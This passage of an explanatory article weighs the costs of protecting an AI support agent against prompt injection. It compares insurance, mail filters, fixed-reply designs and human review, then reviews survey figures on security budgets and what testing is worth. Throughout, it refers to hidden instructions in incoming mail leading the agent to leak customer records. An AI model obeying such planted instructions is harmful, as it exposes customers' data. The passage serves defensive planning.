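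A company with $5 million of capital might accept, because a $4 million breach would take most of it. If its owners judge losses as a percentage of capital, they would pay up to about $90,100 a year for full cover. At the same rate, though, the best policy for them would pay only about $2 million of a $4 million breach.

Henry Skeoch added this choice to the Gordon–Loeb model in 2022, letting a risk-averse company divide its money between protection and insurance. Skeoch found that the company should buy some of each as long as the premium is below a certain limit. For the $5 million company, that limit is about five times the expected payout. For a company with $500 million of capital, it is less than 1% above the expected payout, so a policy with a 60% loss ratio is far too expensive.

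The table shows the best plans for the $5 million company, assuming the insurer can see how well protected the agent is and prices the policy accordingly.

| Plan | Protection | Premium | Capital left after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection only | $52,900 | $0 | $0.9 million |
| Protection and insurance | $44,200 | $30,900 | $2.9 million |

Buying insurance lets the company spend $8,700 less on protection. In the model from *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams, 2017), insurance also reduces total investment in security, whether or not the premium is fair. US officials have hoped that insurance would instead encourage prevention.

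Insurance can also increase protection. Suppose a customer's contract requires the risk-neutral company to buy full insurance. Each dollar by which protection reduces the expected loss then cuts the premium by $1.67, so the best spending on protection rises from $34,700 to $47,700.

This incentive disappears if the insurer can't see the protection. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Ehrlich and Becker concluded that insurance would then usually discourage self-protection, a problem known as moral hazard. A fully insured company would have no financial reason to spend money on filters. An insurer that expected this would have to charge $333,000 a year to cover the full 5% risk, more than the agent's work is worth.

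A cap on records is a closer substitute for insurance. If restricting the agent's access cuts the cost of a breach to $400,000, the best protection costs about $4,100 and leaves an expected loss of $14,100. Full cover would cost $23,600, but the $5 million company would pay at most $14,700 for it because it can survive a $400,000 loss. At this price, the company should buy no cover at all.

The 60% loss ratio may also be optimistic. Skeoch and Ioannidis (2023) argue in *The Barriers to Sustainable Risk Transfer in the Cyber-Insurance Market* that the conditions for efficient cyber premiums are highly unlikely to be met, because threats keep changing and companies share little data. Both problems are probably worse for agents. The comparison also assumes that the policy pays, which is uncertain when its wording doesn't mention AI.

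### Three ways to spend the money

Suppose the agent sends 100,000 replies a year and each saves an employee six minutes at $30 an hour, which accounts for the $300,000 that its work is worth. The company has $34,700 to spend on controls and considers three options. Their prices and the amounts of work lost are assumptions.

1. **Filters.** The company spends the whole budget on software that inspects incoming mail, and on engineers to run it. This cuts the chance of a breach by 78%, as the formula predicts. It is also what filters achieved per attempt in the first of Anthropic's coding tests. The filters wrongly block 2% of the agent's work, worth $6,000.
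2. **No way to send data out.** The agent can still read everything, but it answers only by choosing from a list of fixed messages. Ordinary software fills in the order details from the sender's own record. An attacker can get almost nothing out through the choice of message. The redesign costs $10,000 a year, and fixed messages can't deal with 40% of the mail, so the company loses $120,000 of work.
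3. **Review of risky actions.** An employee checks any reply that follows a search of more than one customer's records or contains a link. That is a fifth of replies, or 20,000 checks at 50 cents each. The delay costs the company a tenth of those replies' value, or $6,000. Together, the rule and the reviewers stop 80% of leaks.

| Decision | Spending | Work lost | Expected loss left | Total cost | Total if a breach costs $20 million |
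|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | $0 | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Filters | $34,700 | $6,000 | $44,700 | $85,400 | $264,300 |
| No way to send data out | $10,000 | $120,000 | about $0 | $130,000 | $130,000 |
| Review of risky actions | $10,000 | $6,000 | $40,000 | $56,000 | $216,000 |

Review is cheapest at $4 million, but that depends on a catch rate that nobody has published. If reviewers stopped fewer than about 65% of leaks, filters would be cheaper. The estimate for filters has a similar weakness, since the 78% reduction is per attempt, and a persistent attacker broke nearly as many coding scenarios with filters as without them.

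Checking the other 80,000 replies would cost $40,000, as much as the entire remaining expected loss, so it would gain the company nothing. Adding $10,000 of filters to the partial review would halve that loss, but if the filters also block 2% of the agent's work, the company gains only about $4,000.

Removing the ability to send data out is the only option whose cost doesn't rise with the size of the loss. It becomes cheaper than review once a breach would cost more than about $11.4 million. For a $4 million breach, it would still be the best choice if fixed messages could handle more than about 85% of the mail. A company can check whether they could by looking at a month of old emails before it changes anything.

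The three options stop only prompt injection. If half of the 5% chance comes from stolen access keys and badly configured systems, each option can prevent at most $100,000 a year in expected losses. Review, at a total cost of $136,000, and filters, at $163,100, would still be worth buying. But removing the ability to send data out would cost more than doing nothing, because it would give up $120,000 of work to prevent a $100,000 expected loss.

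### What organizations report spending

Few organizations could say what they spend on securing an agent. The security research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search surveyed 500 American security executives for their 2026 budget report, and 69% chose AI as a priority for new spending, more than chose anything else (Muncaster, 2026, *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*). But only 24% track AI separately in their security budgets, and another 38% pay for it out of IT, data or innovation budgets (Hinton, 2026, *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink*).

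AI accounted for 3% of total security spending. According to Jones (2026), *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*, security budgets range from about $1 million a year at companies with revenue of $100 million or less to more than $30 million at those with revenue above $10 billion. Three percent of those budgets is about $30,000 and more than $900,000. The lower figure is close to the support agent's $34,700 but isn't evidence for it, because the AI line covers the whole company and can include AI tools that help the security team, which don't protect the company's own agents.

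Arkose Labs (2026) got a higher figure from 300 security leaders, who allocated about 6% of their budgets to AI-agent risk. *Funding Has Limited Security Readiness* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that 97% of them expected a serious security or fraud incident driven by AI agents within a year. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against such incidents, presents this as a huge gap in funding. The two percentages can't show a gap, because neither measures how much an incident would cost or how much risk the next dollar would remove. Some of the 6% presumably also goes to defending against other people's agents.

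Estimates of how fast security budgets are growing also differ. IANS found average growth of 4% in 2025 and 5% in 2026, though the median company's budget did not grow in 2026. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) reports 12% growth in 2025, based on responses from about 300 security leaders around the world. The samples differ, and neither is a random sample of companies.

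BCG also asked what protections companies had in place. Of the 70 people who answered, only 23% said their companies monitored or logged their agents, and fewer than 20% said they used prompt-injection detection. BCG says companies with more of these controls reported far less serious harm, but the comparison is between 18 respondents with many controls and 26 with few.

What companies spend seems to depend more on their finances than on their risk. In the IANS survey, 78% of the security chiefs with shrinking budgets blamed companywide cost-cutting. Budgets grew by 14% on average at companies backed by venture capital and by 1% at government bodies, and differences in how fast the threats grew probably don't explain that gap. KPMG's *A risk based approach to cyber budgets* (2026) also describes security budgets as often poorly aligned with the actual risk. KPMG has a commercial interest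 in this view because it advises companies on such budgets, but the IANS figures support it.

A common shortcut is to spend a fixed share of the IT budget on security. DIGIT (2025) reports that the average share in the IANS surveys rose from 8.6% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2024, then fell to 10.9% in 2025. Security spending still grew in 2025, and the researchers think the share fell because other IT spending recovered. A company that followed the average with a flat IT budget would have cut its security budget by about 8% that year, for a reason unrelated to security.

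Benchmarks for security's share of IT spending also vary. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports that a 2026 survey by RH-ISAC, a security group for retail and hospitality companies, put it at 5.8%, about half the IANS figure. The same survey put IT spending at 3.9% of revenue and security spending at 0.75%, which would make security's share about 19%. Averages of ratios needn't be consistent with each other, but a threefold difference suggests that respondents counted different things or that different companies answered each question.

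Even an accurate share would not depend on what the agent can access. If the model costs $10,000 a year to run, a 10.9% share is $1,090, whether the agent can read one customer's record or a million. The Smith School of Business recommends judging security by measures of risk rather than by accounting variances, the gaps between planned and actual spending. A manager who stays within budget does well on accounting variances even after giving an agent access to the entire customer database.

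### When a test is worth more than another control

The company may get more for its money by learning how vulnerable the agent is. Suppose the 5% chance of a breach is an average of two possibilities. The agent may have a weakness that attackers can exploit repeatedly, which gives a 20% chance of a breach each year, or it may be sound, which gives a 1% chance. The average is 5% if the company thinks there is about a 21% chance that the agent has the weakness.

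Without more information, the company should spend $34,700, for an expected total cost of $79,400. If it could test whether the agent is weak or sound, it would spend $79,400 on a weak agent and $10,000 on a sound one.

| Case | Probability | Best spending | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 21% | $79,400 | $168,900 |
| Sound agent | 79% | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Average with a perfect test | | | $59,200 |
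| Average without a test | | | $79,400 |

The perfect test is worth about $20,200 a year, the difference between the last two rows. Real tests miss some weaknesses. A test that finds a weakness 80% of the time and never gives a false alarm is worth about $12,700.

If such a test costs $10,000, the company gains $2,700 by buying it. Spending the same $10,000 on more controls, on top of the $34,700, would leave it $1,800 worse off. For a company that has spent little so far, more controls are the better purchase. Raising spending on controls from $10,000 to $20,000 lowers the total cost by $23,300, more than even a perfect test is worth.

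A test has value only if its result could change what the company does. If the company already knew that the chance was either 4% or 6%, with equal probability, finding out which would be worth only about $450. Similarly, Xu and colleagues prove that information about customers and logs makes an insurer's premium more accurate exactly when buyers of the same product have different expected claims.

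Finding out what a breach would cost can be even cheaper. The company may not know whether a breach would cost $1 million or $7 million, because nobody has counted the records the agent can reach. If the two are equally likely, knowing the answer is worth about $7,900 a year, and a database administrator could probably do the count in an afternoon. The company can also use the count to decide which records the agent doesn't need.

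According to *Bi-level optimization of security investment and insurance pricing*, an in-depth risk assessment can also help a company that buys insurance avoid having a claim denied, and can prevent it from alternating between spending too little and too much.

The number of attacks is the hardest input to narrow, and testing can't measure it. If the company keeps the mail sent to its support address and searches it for hidden instructions, it gets a minimum count of the attempts in a year. Three attempts would lead to a very different budget from three thousand, and the search costs little once the company has kept the mail.
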